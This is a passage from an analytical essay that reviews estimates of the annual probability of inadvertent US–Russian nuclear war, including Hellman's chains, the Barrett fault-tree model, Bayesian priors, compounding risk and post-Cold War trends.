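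The absence so far of a nuclear war started by a false alarm can also be used to set an upper limit on its annual probability. If that probability is *p*, the chance of 66 years without such a war is (1 − *p*)^66. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 4.4 percent, so 4.4 percent is the 95 percent upper limit. Barrett and colleagues did the same calculation for the 37 years from 1975, when they assume the present warning systems and procedures were in place, to 2012. Their limit was 8 percent, which they conceded many readers would find too high to be useful. Extending their period to 2026 lowers the limit to 5.7 percent.

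The average and the limit both depend on an assumed prior, so neither is a measurement. A uniform prior implies an average risk of 50 percent a year before any evidence, and 66 years without an accidental nuclear war reduce that to 1.5 percent. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and 100 percent and gives 0.7 percent from the same record. The uniform prior also gives 1.5 percent for any other event that has not happened in 66 years, however implausible. If an analyst applies it separately to a war started by an American mistake and a war started by a Russian one, each gets 1.5 percent, and the total doubles to 3 percent without any new evidence.

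The upper limit can be calculated without a prior, but it can only rule out high values. If the true risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of 66 years without a war would be 52 percent. If it were 0.1 percent, the chance would be 94 percent. The record is therefore less than twice as likely under the lower risk, even though the two risks differ by a factor of ten.

The risk also varied greatly from year to year. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman suggests that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk of major nuclear war since 1955. Hellman, who has spent years trying to apply reactor safety methods to nuclear deterrence, still uses a constant annual risk for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

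### Breaking the disaster into steps

Hellman uses the supersonic airliner Concorde to show how near misses can help in estimating risk. Until July 2000 nobody had died in a Concorde crash, so on its record it looked safer than any ordinary airliner. Then a tire hit debris and burst, rupturing a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Before that crash, Concorde's tires had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of subsonic airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. An analyst who estimated the probability of each step separately could have seen the danger before anyone died.

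In 2008 Hellman did this for a crisis over Cuba. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains the four steps:

- **An event that could start a crisis.** He found three in 50 years, or 6 percent a year: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defenses in Eastern Europe.
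- **The crisis itself.** One of the three events led to a major crisis, which gives a probability of one third. Multiplying the two steps gives a crisis risk of 2 percent a year.
- **The use of a nuclear weapon.** He put this at 10 to 50 percent once a crisis was under way.
- **Full-scale war.** He used 10 to 50 percent again for the chance that the first use would escalate.

The four steps together give a risk of 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. Hellman called this estimate a lower bound because it covered only one way deterrence could fail.

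The first two steps use very little historical data. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, point out that if history had gone slightly differently, there might have been one starting event, or five. For the third step, Hellman drew on what Kennedy and his advisers said about the 1962 crisis. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while Bundy put them at about 1 percent. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted the optimists because they had not known about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines or the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. That is a good reason to think Bundy's figure is too low, but it does not show by how much. Using 1 percent instead of 10 percent would lower the bottom of Hellman's range to 0.002 percent a year.

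The chain also covers every route from a Cuban crisis to full-scale war. A false alarm is one route, but others include a deliberate strike or an invasion that Soviet troops met with nuclear weapons.

### Alarms that last too long

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modeled the sequence from warning to launch in a crisis and found that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning. They thought both superpowers expected to do so in a serious crisis. On that assumption, NORAD's alarm data implied about a 50 percent chance that a lengthy crisis would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

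Simple arithmetic shows how the figure can be so high. From 1977 to 1983, American officers held an average of 143 missile display conferences a year, or about 12 every 30 days. If officers failed to resolve just one in 17 of these alarms in time, the chance of at least one such failure in a 30-day crisis would be about 50 percent.

This probability assumes that a long crisis is already under way and that both sides have adopted launch on warning. Leaders facing an unresolved alarm could also decide to wait, so it is not the chance of a war. Wallace doubted that they would have a real choice. In an interview with Banner (1986), in *Untrustworthy PALS*, he put the decision time at less than a minute and argued that a person with so little time performs no better than a computer. His estimate reflected the weapons of the time, including American Pershing II missiles in Europe and Soviet submarines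 close to the American coast. The United States and the Soviet Union later eliminated the Pershing IIs under a 1987 treaty.

### The fault tree

Barrett and colleagues took the probability of a crisis from Hellman and the treatment of unresolved alarms from Wallace's team, then added the chance that leaders would launch. They also allowed for false alarms in calm periods, which most earlier analysts had ignored.

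Their method, a fault tree, starts with the disaster and works backward to the events that could cause it. Where several conditions must all hold, the model multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of several events would be enough, it adds their rates. Inadvertent war requires a false sign of attack that reaches the leaders, and a decision to launch. The false sign can come from three sources:

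- an alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, in calm or in crisis
- a lesser alarm, at the level of a display conference, that officers cannot resolve in time during a crisis
- a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like an attack by the other country

Few of the inputs are known with any precision, so the model uses a range of values for each. A computer picked a value from each range, calculated the risk and repeated this 10,000 times. The ranges below come from the paper and from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*.

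| Input | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's count |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Display-level alarms in each country | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD data, 1977–1983 |
| Threat-assessment alarms | 0 or 2 a year | NORAD data, 1977–1983 |
| Average time to resolve a display-level alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
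| Chance that leaders launch in a calm period | Any value, average 33% | One past alarm, no launch |
| Chance that leaders launch in a crisis | Any value, average 50% | No past cases |

Terrorism mattered little in the model. In its main version, terrorist attacks produced alarms that reached leaders at a median rate of 0.06 percent a year, compared with 1 percent for ordinary false alarms.

### One path through the tree

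Suppose that American officers see what looks like an ICBM attack during a crisis, and take a middle value for each input.

1. The chance that a crisis begins in a given year is 2 percent, and the crisis lasts 21.5 days.
2. At 143 display-level alarms a year, about 8.4 occur during the crisis. Half of these, 4.2, look like ICBMs.
3. The model assumes that one type of sensor is enough evidence in a crisis, which leaves about 20 minutes to decide. If officers take *y* minutes on average to resolve an alarm, the chance that one lasts longer than *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*). Here that is e^(−20.25/3.5), or 0.3 percent, so the crisis produces about 0.013 unresolved alarms.
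4. Assume that officers pass every unresolved alarm to the president, who launches half the time. This gives about 0.0065 launches per crisis.
5. Multiplying by the 2 percent chance of a crisis gives 0.013 percent a year, or about one in 8,000.

The likelihood depends heavily on how much time there is to resolve the alarm. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the president would have less than ten minutes. With exactly ten minutes, the chance that an alarm goes unresolved rises from 0.3 percent to almost 6 percent.

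If the alarm instead shows a missile from a nearby submarine, the middle value for decision time is 3.25 minutes, and about 40 percent of alarms last longer than that. A crisis would then produce between one and two unresolved alarms on the American side alone. With the other inputs unchanged, the annual risk from this path is 1.1 percent, nearly 90 times the ICBM figure. That is slightly more than the full model's average for all crisis paths combined, presumably because officers in the full model can stop some alarms before they reach the president.

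The model puts Russia's decision time for a submarine attack at effectively zero, so it counts every alarm of that kind as unresolved. The assumption that both countries behave alike matters most here. If Podvig is right that Russian leaders would wait for nuclear explosions, they would not have to decide before the missile was due to land, and most of the risk from these alarms would disappear.

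### The results

The model has two versions with different assumptions about calm periods. In the "Danger Calm" version, leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time, while in the "Safe Calm" version they would believe one only during a crisis.

| Annual probability of inadvertent US–Russian war | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Middle 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

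The mean (2 percent) is more than twice the median (0.9 percent) because a minority of runs combined several pessimistic inputs and gave very high risks. The most likely values lie near the bottom of each range. Both figures describe the same results, and neither makes sense without the range.

Barrett and colleagues advised readers to rely more on ranges and overall trends than on particular values. They thought some inputs were probably too high, including the chance of a crisis, which they based mainly on the Cold War. But they also left out many ways the system could fail, so the total might be too low. They noted in 2013 that relations with Russia could get worse, and the war in Ukraine has since weakened the case that their crisis figure is too high.

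### How much comes from the prior

No leader has ever launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, so the model has to estimate the probability of such a launch from a record that contains none. It uses the same uniform prior as the 66-year calculation. If leaders have faced *n* serious false alarms without launching, the average estimate is again 1/(*n* + 2).

For calm periods, the authors counted one such case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, so the formula gives an average launch probability of one third. It is hard to believe that a president would respond to one in three peacetime false alarms by starting a nuclear war. The figure is high because the prior began at 50 percent and a single case can lower it only a little.

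Even that case is doubtful. Podvig finds no good evidence that Yeltsin took part in a launch decision in 1995. If he did not, no leader has faced such an alarm, so *n* falls to zero and the average launch probability rises to one half, which means that a less alarming account of that year's events increases the estimated danger.

The formula also estimates how often a serious alarm reaches the leaders. In NORAD's data, threat assessment conferences averaged 0.86 a year. If Russia had the same rate, the two countries together would have had about 63 between 1975 and 2012. The model assumes none of them reached the leaders, which gives an average chance of 1/65, or 1.5 percent, that the next one will. Multiplying 1.7 alarms a year by 1.5 percent and then by one third gives a risk of about 0.87 percent a year in calm periods.

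Now suppose there had been half as many false alarms. The estimated chance of each one reaching the leaders would rise to about 3 percent, because fewer alarms would have passed without reaching them, and the risk would be 0.85 percent, almost the same as before. Barrett and colleagues found the same effect when they varied the alarm rate in the full model, although it was weaker in the version that allowed launches only in a crisis.

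This simplified calculation uses averages and leaves out much of the model, but it shows where the calm-period risk comes from. Most of it comes from counting no alarms as having reached the leaders in 37 years, combined with a one-in-three guess about whether they would have launched. How often NORAD's equipment failed has little effect. The model also treats the Norwegian rocket inconsistently. It counts the rocket as an alarm that reached Russian leaders when estimating whether they would launch, but not when estimating how often alarms get that far. Treating the rocket the same way in both estimates would raise the simplified result to 1.3 percent if the alarm did not reach them and 1.7 percent if it did.

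Changing the guess about leaders affects the estimate far more. If they would launch on only one in a hundred such alarms, rather than one in three, the calm-period risk would be about 0.03 percent a year. The historical record cannot show which figure is more accurate.

The crisis figure of 50 percent has even less support, since it is the middle of the range from 0 to 100. The authors found no applicable case. The closest is Moorestown's false report in October 1962 that a missile was heading for Tampa. It came too late for Kennedy to make any decision, so it is weak evidence of what a president would do.

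### Old alarms in a new system

The alarm rates come from seven years of American data that are now more than 40 years old. The United States and Russia have since replaced satellites, radars and computers, and nobody outside the two governments knows whether alarms have become more or less common. Barrett and colleagues also used the American rates for Russia, although Soviet satellites in the early 1980s were notoriously unreliable.

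The counts also mix very different events, including real Soviet missile tests. The model assumes that a threat assessment conference usually means one type of sensor raised an alarm and another confirmed it. None of the four conferences that Hart and Goldwater described involved a false alarm of this kind. Officers called the June 1980 conference after concluding that there was no threat, so counting it as a warning that might have convinced a president overstates the danger.

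The model also assumes that false alarms occur at random and are no more common in a crisis than at other times, which probably makes the risk look too low. In 1962 the crisis contributed to the Moorestown error by drawing another facility away from its usual work. Military exercises, aircraft movements and tired crews could all make alarms more frequent or harder to resolve when leaders are most ready to believe them.

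In a sensitivity analysis, the uncertain inputs with the most influence on the results included the time available to decide, the number of threat assessment conferences, the split between land-based and submarine missiles, and the chance that leaders would launch. Better records could narrow the uncertainty about the number of conferences, but they would help much less with the chance of a launch, which depends on what a few people would do in a situation none of them has faced.

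### Estimates for all nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues compared their median of 0.9 percent with Hellman's estimate of about 1 percent a year for all causes, though they recognized that the two numbers described different things. The similarity between the estimates is weak support for either, partly because their model used Hellman's crisis probability. Also, if false alarms alone carried a risk of nearly 1 percent, the total risk from all causes should be higher.

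Hellman (2020) later replaced his four-step chain with a simpler argument in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, considering only powers of ten. A risk of 10 percent a year seemed too high, because the chance of surviving 60 years would have been less than one in 500. A risk of 0.1 percent a year seemed too low, because present policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. That left 1 percent, which he took to cover a range from about 0.3 to 3 percent. He had informally polled about 1,000 people, and the vast majority agreed with both limits.

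The upper limit is convincing, but the lower one relies on the intuition that 0.1 percent a year is too low, which isn't proved by many people sharing it. In his later chapter, Hellman defended the lower limit by arguing that one major crisis in 66 years implies about 15 in 1,000 years, and that at least one of the 15 would probably end in nuclear war. That is true if each crisis is about as dangerous as Kennedy thought. But if each has a 1 percent chance of ending in war, as Bundy thought, the chance that at least one of 15 does so is only 14 percent. The argument therefore depends on how likely a crisis is to end in war, the same disputed judgment that the 2008 chain depends on.

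Two other estimates use historical crises in different ways:

- Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, applied Bayes's theorem to three routes to nuclear war: an international crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war. He put the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50 percent, equivalent to a constant risk of just over 1 percent a year.
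- Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, counted only two major incidents, the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet false alarm of 1983. One gap of 21 years and another of at least 36 gave an average of 57 years between incidents. Graves combined this with a range of probabilities that an incident would lead to war and estimated an 11 percent chance of nuclear war in the next 40 years, or about 0.3 percent a year.

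Both approaches are fragile because they rely on so few events. If the General Staff would have rejected the 1983 alarm whatever Petrov reported, as Podvig believes, the incident may not belong on Graves's list. A current war can also raise the risk far above the long-term average. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, that is a rise from about 1 percent a year to 17 percent.

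### What experts and forecasters think

Surveys do not require a model, but respondents still have to make the same judgments. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of national security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Barrett and colleagues used it for their terrorism inputs because 79 percent of respondents thought terrorists were the more likely attackers, but they suspected that the survey's design had raised the estimates. No such attack took place in the following decade, although that alone does not prove the experts wrong.

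For a larger study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records how likely it is that a nuclear catastrophe will kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist put the chance at 5 percent, or about 0.24 percent a year, and the median forecaster put it at 1 percent, or about 0.05 percent a year.

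| Estimate | Event | Approximate chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, Danger Calm | Inadvertent US–Russian war | 2% mean, 0.9% median |
| Barrett and colleagues, Safe Calm | Inadvertent US–Russian war | 1% mean, 0.3% median |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a Cuban crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale war from any cause | 1%, range 0.3% to 3% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war from any cause, past average | Just over 1% |
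| Graves | Nuclear war from any cause | 0.3% |
| Specialists, 2024 | More than 10 million nuclear deaths | 0.24% |
| Forecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million nuclear deaths | 0.05% |

These figures cannot all be right. A full US–Russian exchange would kill far more than 10 million people, so the survey answers should include that danger and all others. Yet the specialists' median for all dangers is about a quarter of the Danger Calm median for false alarms alone, and the forecasters' is about a twentieth. Both groups evidently thought a mistaken launch by leaders much less likely than the one-in-three guess used in the model. Lowering that guess seems reasonable, but neither group has a record of successful predictions about nuclear war to show that it lowered the guess by the right amount.

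### A fuller map without a number

In 2018 two of the model's three authors, Baum and Barrett, took a more cautious approach with Robert de Neufville and set out 14 ways that a nuclear war could begin. In six, a government knowingly strikes first, during a crisis or a conventional war. In the other eight, it believes that it is retaliating. Four of those eight start with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist attack. The other four start with a false alarm, which can come from a military exercise, a harmless event such as a research rocket, a human error or a technical fault.

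An analyst could estimate the total risk by multiplying how often each kind of event occurs by the chance that it leads to war, then adding the results. Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents as a start but declined to calculate a probability. They thought it would take considerable guesswork and would probably be quite mistaken, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war. Their paper also has some of the weaknesses of popular accounts. It attributes NORAD's 1979 alarm to a wrongly loaded training tape and describes Russia as having nearly launched in 1995.

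The number of incidents in each category is not a reliable guide to its risk either, because the authors searched more thoroughly for some kinds than for others and expected to have found a larger share of the American cases. The list is more useful for matching precautions to dangers. Better sensors, for example, could help distinguish a research rocket from an attack, but would not prevent a deliberate first strike.

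### The official view of these methods

Barrett wrote for RAND in 2016 that the United States did not appear to consistently use any one method to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Congress later commissioned a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, published in 2023 as *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*. The committee reviewed the methods but did not estimate the probability of nuclear war. It thought the shortage of direct evidence and the heavy reliance on expert judgment seriously limited any such estimate, but accepted that structured analysis could help officials examine their assumptions.

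The Barrett model can sensibly be used to show what someone would have to believe to defend an annual risk of 2 percent or 0.02 percent, though it cannot establish which figure is right. An official who thinks 2 percent is absurdly high would have to say which input is wrong, and would most likely pick the chance that a president would launch. An official with access to NORAD's records since the mid-1980s could also replace the old alarm counts, which no outside researcher can do.

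## Does a small yearly risk make an accident inevitable?

Campaigners against nuclear weapons often argue that the exact annual probability hardly matters, because a risk repeated every year must end in disaster. In a timeline of close calls, the Future of Life Institute (2016), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, warned that with thousands of weapons ready to launch, "an accident is bound to occur eventually". It meant an accidental nuclear war, since crashes and fires involving nuclear weapons have already happened many times. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark (2015), wrote in *Nuclear Weapons FAQs* that if the risk of global nuclear war is 1 percent a year, there will probably be one within a century and almost certainly within a few hundred years. He concluded that deterrence cannot work in the long term unless the risk of accidental war falls to zero.

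### Compounding a constant risk

Suppose the chance of war is *p* each year. The chance of avoiding war is then 1 − *p* over one year, (1 − *p*)^2 over two years, and (1 − *p*)^*n* over *n* years. The chance of at least one war in *n* years is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table applies this formula to the Danger Calm version of Barrett and colleagues' false-alarm model.

| Annual probability | Place in the model's results | Chance of war within 100 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
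|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Bottom of the middle 90% | 2% | About 3,500 |
| 0.9% | Median | 60% | 77 |
| 2% | Mean | 87% | 34 |
| 7% | Top of the middle 90% | Over 99.9% | 10 |

Tegmark's arithmetic is right. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of nuclear war is 63 percent over one century and 95 percent over three. Hellman made the same calculation for a child born today who lives 85 years. A risk of a third of a percent a year gives that child a 25 percent chance of seeing a nuclear war, and 3 percent a year gives a 92 percent chance.

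But the exact value of *p* matters a great deal over any period that people can plan for. At 0.02 percent a year, a war remains less likely than not until about the year 5500. The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* points out that people should expect a war in their lifetimes at 2 percent a year but might avoid one for centuries at 0.1 percent, even though nobody could perceive the difference between the two rates.

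Compounding also counts against the most alarming estimates. After 66 years without such a war, the 95 percent upper limit on the yearly risk is 4.4 percent, well below the 7 percent in the table. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", according to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, estimated in 2007 that there was a 20 percent chance each year of a nuclear terrorist attack on an American or European city, according to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019). At that rate, the chance of reaching late 2026 without such an attack would have been little more than 1 percent.

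### When the yearly risk falls

In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), Hellman made an even stronger claim than Tegmark's. He described the world as either in a state of armed defense or in a global war from which it could not return. He argued that war was certain as long as the yearly chance of moving from the first state to the second stayed above zero, however small it was and whether or not it changed over time. He compared this to Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver, in which someone who keeps playing has a 97 percent chance of being shot within 20 turns.

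War is not inevitable if the yearly risk falls fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. If the risk is 1 percent this year and falls by 5 percent of its value each year, it will be 0.95 percent next year and about 0.90 percent the year after. These yearly risks add up to 0.01/0.05, or 20 percent. The chance that war ever happens is slightly lower, about 18 percent, because the sum double-counts futures in which war could have begun in more than one year.

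Permanent peace remains possible if the yearly risks add up to a finite total, *S*, and no single year makes war certain. The chance of permanent peace is the product of (1 − *p*) for every future year, and it lies between 1 − *S* and e^(−*S*). In the example, *S* is 0.2, so the chance is between 80 and 82 percent. If *S* grows without limit, e^(−*S*) shrinks to zero and war is certain in the end.

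This condition is a standard result about infinite products. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, applied it to a yearly risk that falls by a constant proportion, and found that the eventual probability of war stays below 100 percent whatever the starting risk. They also found that war becomes certain if the reductions shrink at a constant rate. For example, if governments cut a 1 percent yearly risk by 5 percent in the first year, but each later cut is 5 percent smaller than the last, the yearly risk levels off at about 0.36 percent and the cumulative probability of war keeps rising toward 100 percent. A safety program that makes good early progress and then slows could follow this path.

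A 1 percent yearly risk that halves every year never reaches zero, but it adds up to only 2 percent over all time. The Strategist reports that people commonly argue for abolition on the grounds that even halving the risk every year would never eliminate it. The same article quotes Garwin's calculation that if a 1 percent yearly risk falls by a fifth each year, the total chance of war is 5 percent.

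A steady decline is hard to sustain, however. In the example of a 5 percent yearly fall, the risk would have to be below 0.08 percent after 50 years and about one in 17,000 after a century, and nobody could check whether it was. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) gives a political reason to doubt that governments would keep reducing the risk. People alive today benefit from deterrence, while much of the expected harm falls on later generations, so each generation has an incentive to leave the problem to the next.

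Rendall argues that the question is when nuclear war will happen, not whether. He cites Avenhaus and colleagues for the claim that any event with a nonzero probability is all but inevitable given enough time, but omits their result about falling risks. He allows for "major change", and accepts that people may solve the problem before a war starts if the risk is low enough. He disagrees with the optimists mostly about how much time is left. He puts the annual risk nearer to 1 percent than to 0.0001 percent, and compares it to murder, saying we can be confident that a city with ten murders a year will have another within a decade unless something changes drastically. Unlike a city's murder rate, though, the rate of accidental nuclear war can't be calculated from past cases, because there have been none.

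Humanity could escape nuclear war even if the yearly risk stayed constant until the danger ended. Hellman's remedy was a third state, a world beyond war, from which there would be no return to danger. If each year brought a 1 percent chance of war and a 4 percent chance of reaching that state, war would come first in one case out of five.

Hellman thought smaller arsenals would not be enough. In a later essay, *Nuclear War*, he wrote that cutting the world's weapons from 50,000 to 25,000 would leave 25,000 potential accidents, and the outcome would still be inevitable. If the annual risk stays constant, he was right about the very long run. But if halving the arsenals also halved a 1 percent annual risk, the chance of war within a century would drop from 63 to 39 percent, and people would have longer to find a permanent solution.

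### Years that affect one another

The formula assumes that the risk in each year is independent of what happened in earlier years. The Strategist objects that the outcome of one human decision can change the odds of the next. It argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962. The Latecomer likewise suggests that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may grow stronger the longer nobody uses them.

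These are good reasons to reject a constant *p*, but they don't invalidate the multiplication. The chance of a long peace is still the product of (1 − *p*) for each year, as long as each *p* is the chance of war in that year given everything that has happened up to then. If leaders learn from a crisis, the later values will be lower. They could also be higher, since a long run of success can make leaders complacent. Rendall's example is NASA before the Challenger disaster, where officials worried less about small design flaws after many successful flights.

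Danger comes in bursts, but that does not lower the long-run risk either. If 90 years of a century carried no risk and the other ten each carried a 10 percent risk, the chance of war over the century would be 65 percent, slightly more than if every year had carried a 1 percent risk.

### Averaging over an unknown risk

Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and compounding an average of the possible values exaggerates the danger. Suppose that *p* is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 2 percent. The average is 1.05 percent, which gives a 65 percent chance of war within a century. But the chance is 10 percent if *p* is 0.1 percent and 87 percent if it is 2 percent, so the overall chance is 48 percent. The first calculation is too high because, if *p* is 2 percent, war will probably happen well before the century ends, and the later years add little to the total chance.

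The same correction applies to the model's results in the table. The 60 percent chance of war is a true median, because the half of the runs with a higher annual risk also have a higher risk over a century. The 87 percent figure comes from compounding the mean annual risk, so it is higher than the average chance of war across the runs. The correction also lowers the simple estimate based on 66 years without an accidental war. With a uniform prior, the average annual risk is 1.5 percent, which compounds to 77 percent over the next century, but accounting for the full range of possible annual risks gives 60 percent. With the Jeffreys prior, the correction lowers the estimate from 53 to 37 percent.

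Years without war also provide evidence about *p*. After a century without war in the two-value example, the probability that *p* was low all along would rise from 50 to 87 percent, and the estimated risk for the following year would fall from 1.05 to 0.34 percent. The estimate would fall because people had better evidence that the risk was low, even though the risk itself had not changed.

### Has the risk fallen since the Cold War?

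The evidence of a decline is strongest for accidents involving the weapons themselves. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser says that official sources list 32 "broken arrows", the US military's term for serious nuclear weapons accidents, between about 1950 and 1980 and none since. He cautions that the count depends heavily on the definition and that the list leaves out many near misses. Still, a drop from about one a year to none in more than four decades is hard to explain by definitions alone, and the end of airborne alert in 1968 removed a major cause of accidents.

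Wildeford (2022) argues in *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* that the risk from false alarms and misread enemy actions has fallen. Wildeford counted ten incidents that might have led to a nuclear exchange if events had gone differently. The danger peaked in the 1960s, and no such incident has occurred since 1995. Wildeford put the chance of another between 2022 and 2032 at 28 percent, and the chance that any one incident would escalate at 5 percent. Multiplying the two gives 1.4 percent for the decade, which Wildeford reports as about 2 percent, or roughly 0.2 percent a year.

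Like the launch probabilities in Barrett's model, the 5 percent figure depends heavily on a prior. Wildeford started from about 10 percent and lowered it because ten incidents had passed without a war. The drop in known incidents is harder to dismiss, because even if the earlier rate had been only ten in 50 years, the chance of seeing none between 1995 and 2022 would be less than 1 percent.

Wildeford attributes the decline to better warning technology, smaller arsenals and more peaceful relations after the Cold War, while acknowledging that tensions have since grown. Wildeford also lists the growing length of time without an incident, which justifies a lower estimate of the risk but doesn't show that the risk itself has fallen.

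One reply to Wildeford's post argued that many close calls may still be unknown. The United States generally declassifies documents after 25 years, and other nuclear-armed states are less open, so researchers have not yet seen the files for most of the period since 1995. This delay could make the period look quiet even if it was not, whereas hiding a constant share of incidents would not by itself create a false decline. Finding incidents in open archives is also slow. According to the same reply, Sagan thought the cases he had uncovered were probably only a small fraction of the total.

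Deciding which incidents to count also takes judgment. The Future of Life Institute's timeline includes a then-recent case in which the Air Force lost contact with 50 missiles. One member of the institute found this case the scariest on the list because it might have led to an accidental launch rather than a false alarm.

Another reply questioned whether newer warning systems are safer. Engineers have improved the sensors, but they have also connected them into larger networks with more points of failure. Normal accident theory gives a reason to take this seriously, though it cannot show whether the extra connections have added more risk than the better sensors have removed. Outsiders cannot tell without recent false-alarm figures, which NORAD no longer publishes.

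Lundgren disagrees with Wildeford about when the danger was greatest. In his model, the risk of war by mishap rose sharply after about 1976, when he assumes the superpowers came under pressure to launch on warning. He estimates that the chance of such a war over 44 years would have been 18 percent under the earlier conditions and 71 percent under the later ones, equivalent to constant risks of about 0.5 and 2.8 percent a year.

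Much of this contrast comes from the weights Lundgren chose. He assumed, for example, that a false missile warning was five times as likely to be mistaken for an attack as another kind of mishap during a crisis. His estimate of the mishap risk actually incurred during the Cold War also falls from 35 to 15 percent without the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, which he treats as the one mishap mistaken for enemy action. If Podvig is right that the General Staff would probably have recognized the alarm as false, the lower figure is more credible. Even so, the model illustrates how launch procedures could raise the risk without an increase in the number of weapons.

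Tegmark thinks the risk certainly fell after 1990 but may have risen considerably since. In a second article, *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), he cites renewed hostility between the United States and Russia and more accurate missiles, which make a first strike more tempting. Submarine-launched missiles can reach most silos in 7 to 13 minutes, leaving leaders little time to check a warning. He also worries that armed forces will hand more of the analysis to computers, which would follow protocol where a person might hesitate.

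The general political climate is an unreliable guide to the trend in risk. Since 1947, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used the Doomsday Clock to show how great it thinks the danger is, setting it at two minutes to midnight in 1953 and seventeen in 1991. Scouras thinks the clock reflected the broad trends in international politics but not short, dangerous episodes. The Cuban missile crisis happened while the clock showed the danger declining, and the August 1991 coup attempt against Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev happened during the period it showed as safest.

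China's growing forces are the clearest reason to doubt that the decline has continued. The reply that questioned the newer networks argued that if China adopts launch on warning, the risk will rise by at least half, and perhaps more while its new system has early faults. The figure of one half assumes that each country prepared to launch on warning adds the same risk, so that going from two such countries to three raises the total by half. But there would also be three pairs of rivals instead of one, and an alarm caused by one rival could affect how a country reads the actions of another. A Chinese government that waited for more evidence, however, would add much less than a third of the danger. The reply also described how a conventional war could turn nuclear by mistake if American cruise missiles flying deep into China looked like an attack on its missile silos.

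Forecasters since the invasion of Ukraine do not seem confident that the danger is fading. According to The Latecomer, prediction markets in May 2024 put the chance of a non-test nuclear detonation by 2035 at 20 percent, or about 2 percent a year. This includes deliberate use and accidental explosions as well as wars started by mistake, so it is not directly comparable with Wildeford's estimate. Risk probably did fall after the Cold War, but largely because of a political change that governments have since partly reversed, so the fall is weak evidence for the steady yearly decline that would keep the total risk finite.

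## Does having fewer weapons make an accident less likely?

Political change after the Cold War probably made nuclear war less likely. It also brought the largest arms cuts in history, and many disarmament advocates give those cuts part of the credit for the lower risk. Joseph Cirincione, who led the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation for reducing nuclear weapons, wrote of the American and Russian stockpiles: "As their numbers come down, so does the risk of nuclear war." Hans Kristensen, Robert Norris and Ivan Oelrich made the narrower claim that excess weapons add danger without adding security. In *Do more nukes really mean more nuclear crises?*, Costlow (2015) quotes both claims and argues that history does not support them.

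### Accidents to the weapons themselves

If every weapon has the same small chance, *r*, of detonating by accident in a given year, and the weapons fail independently, then an arsenal of *N* weapons has a chance of about *N* × *r* of at least one accidental detonation that year. Under these assumptions, halving the number of weapons roughly halves that chance.

American officials reasoned similarly in the 1950s. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a political adviser at the US European Command warned in 1958 that accidents would become more likely as nuclear stockpiles grew in Western Europe. A 1959 study at the Sandia weapons laboratory cited the growing number of weapons as one reason to review their safety. In the late 1960s, safety experts set the limit for the annual risk of an accidental detonation at one in a million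 for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. Divided equally among 10,000 weapons, that is an annual risk of one in ten billion per weapon.

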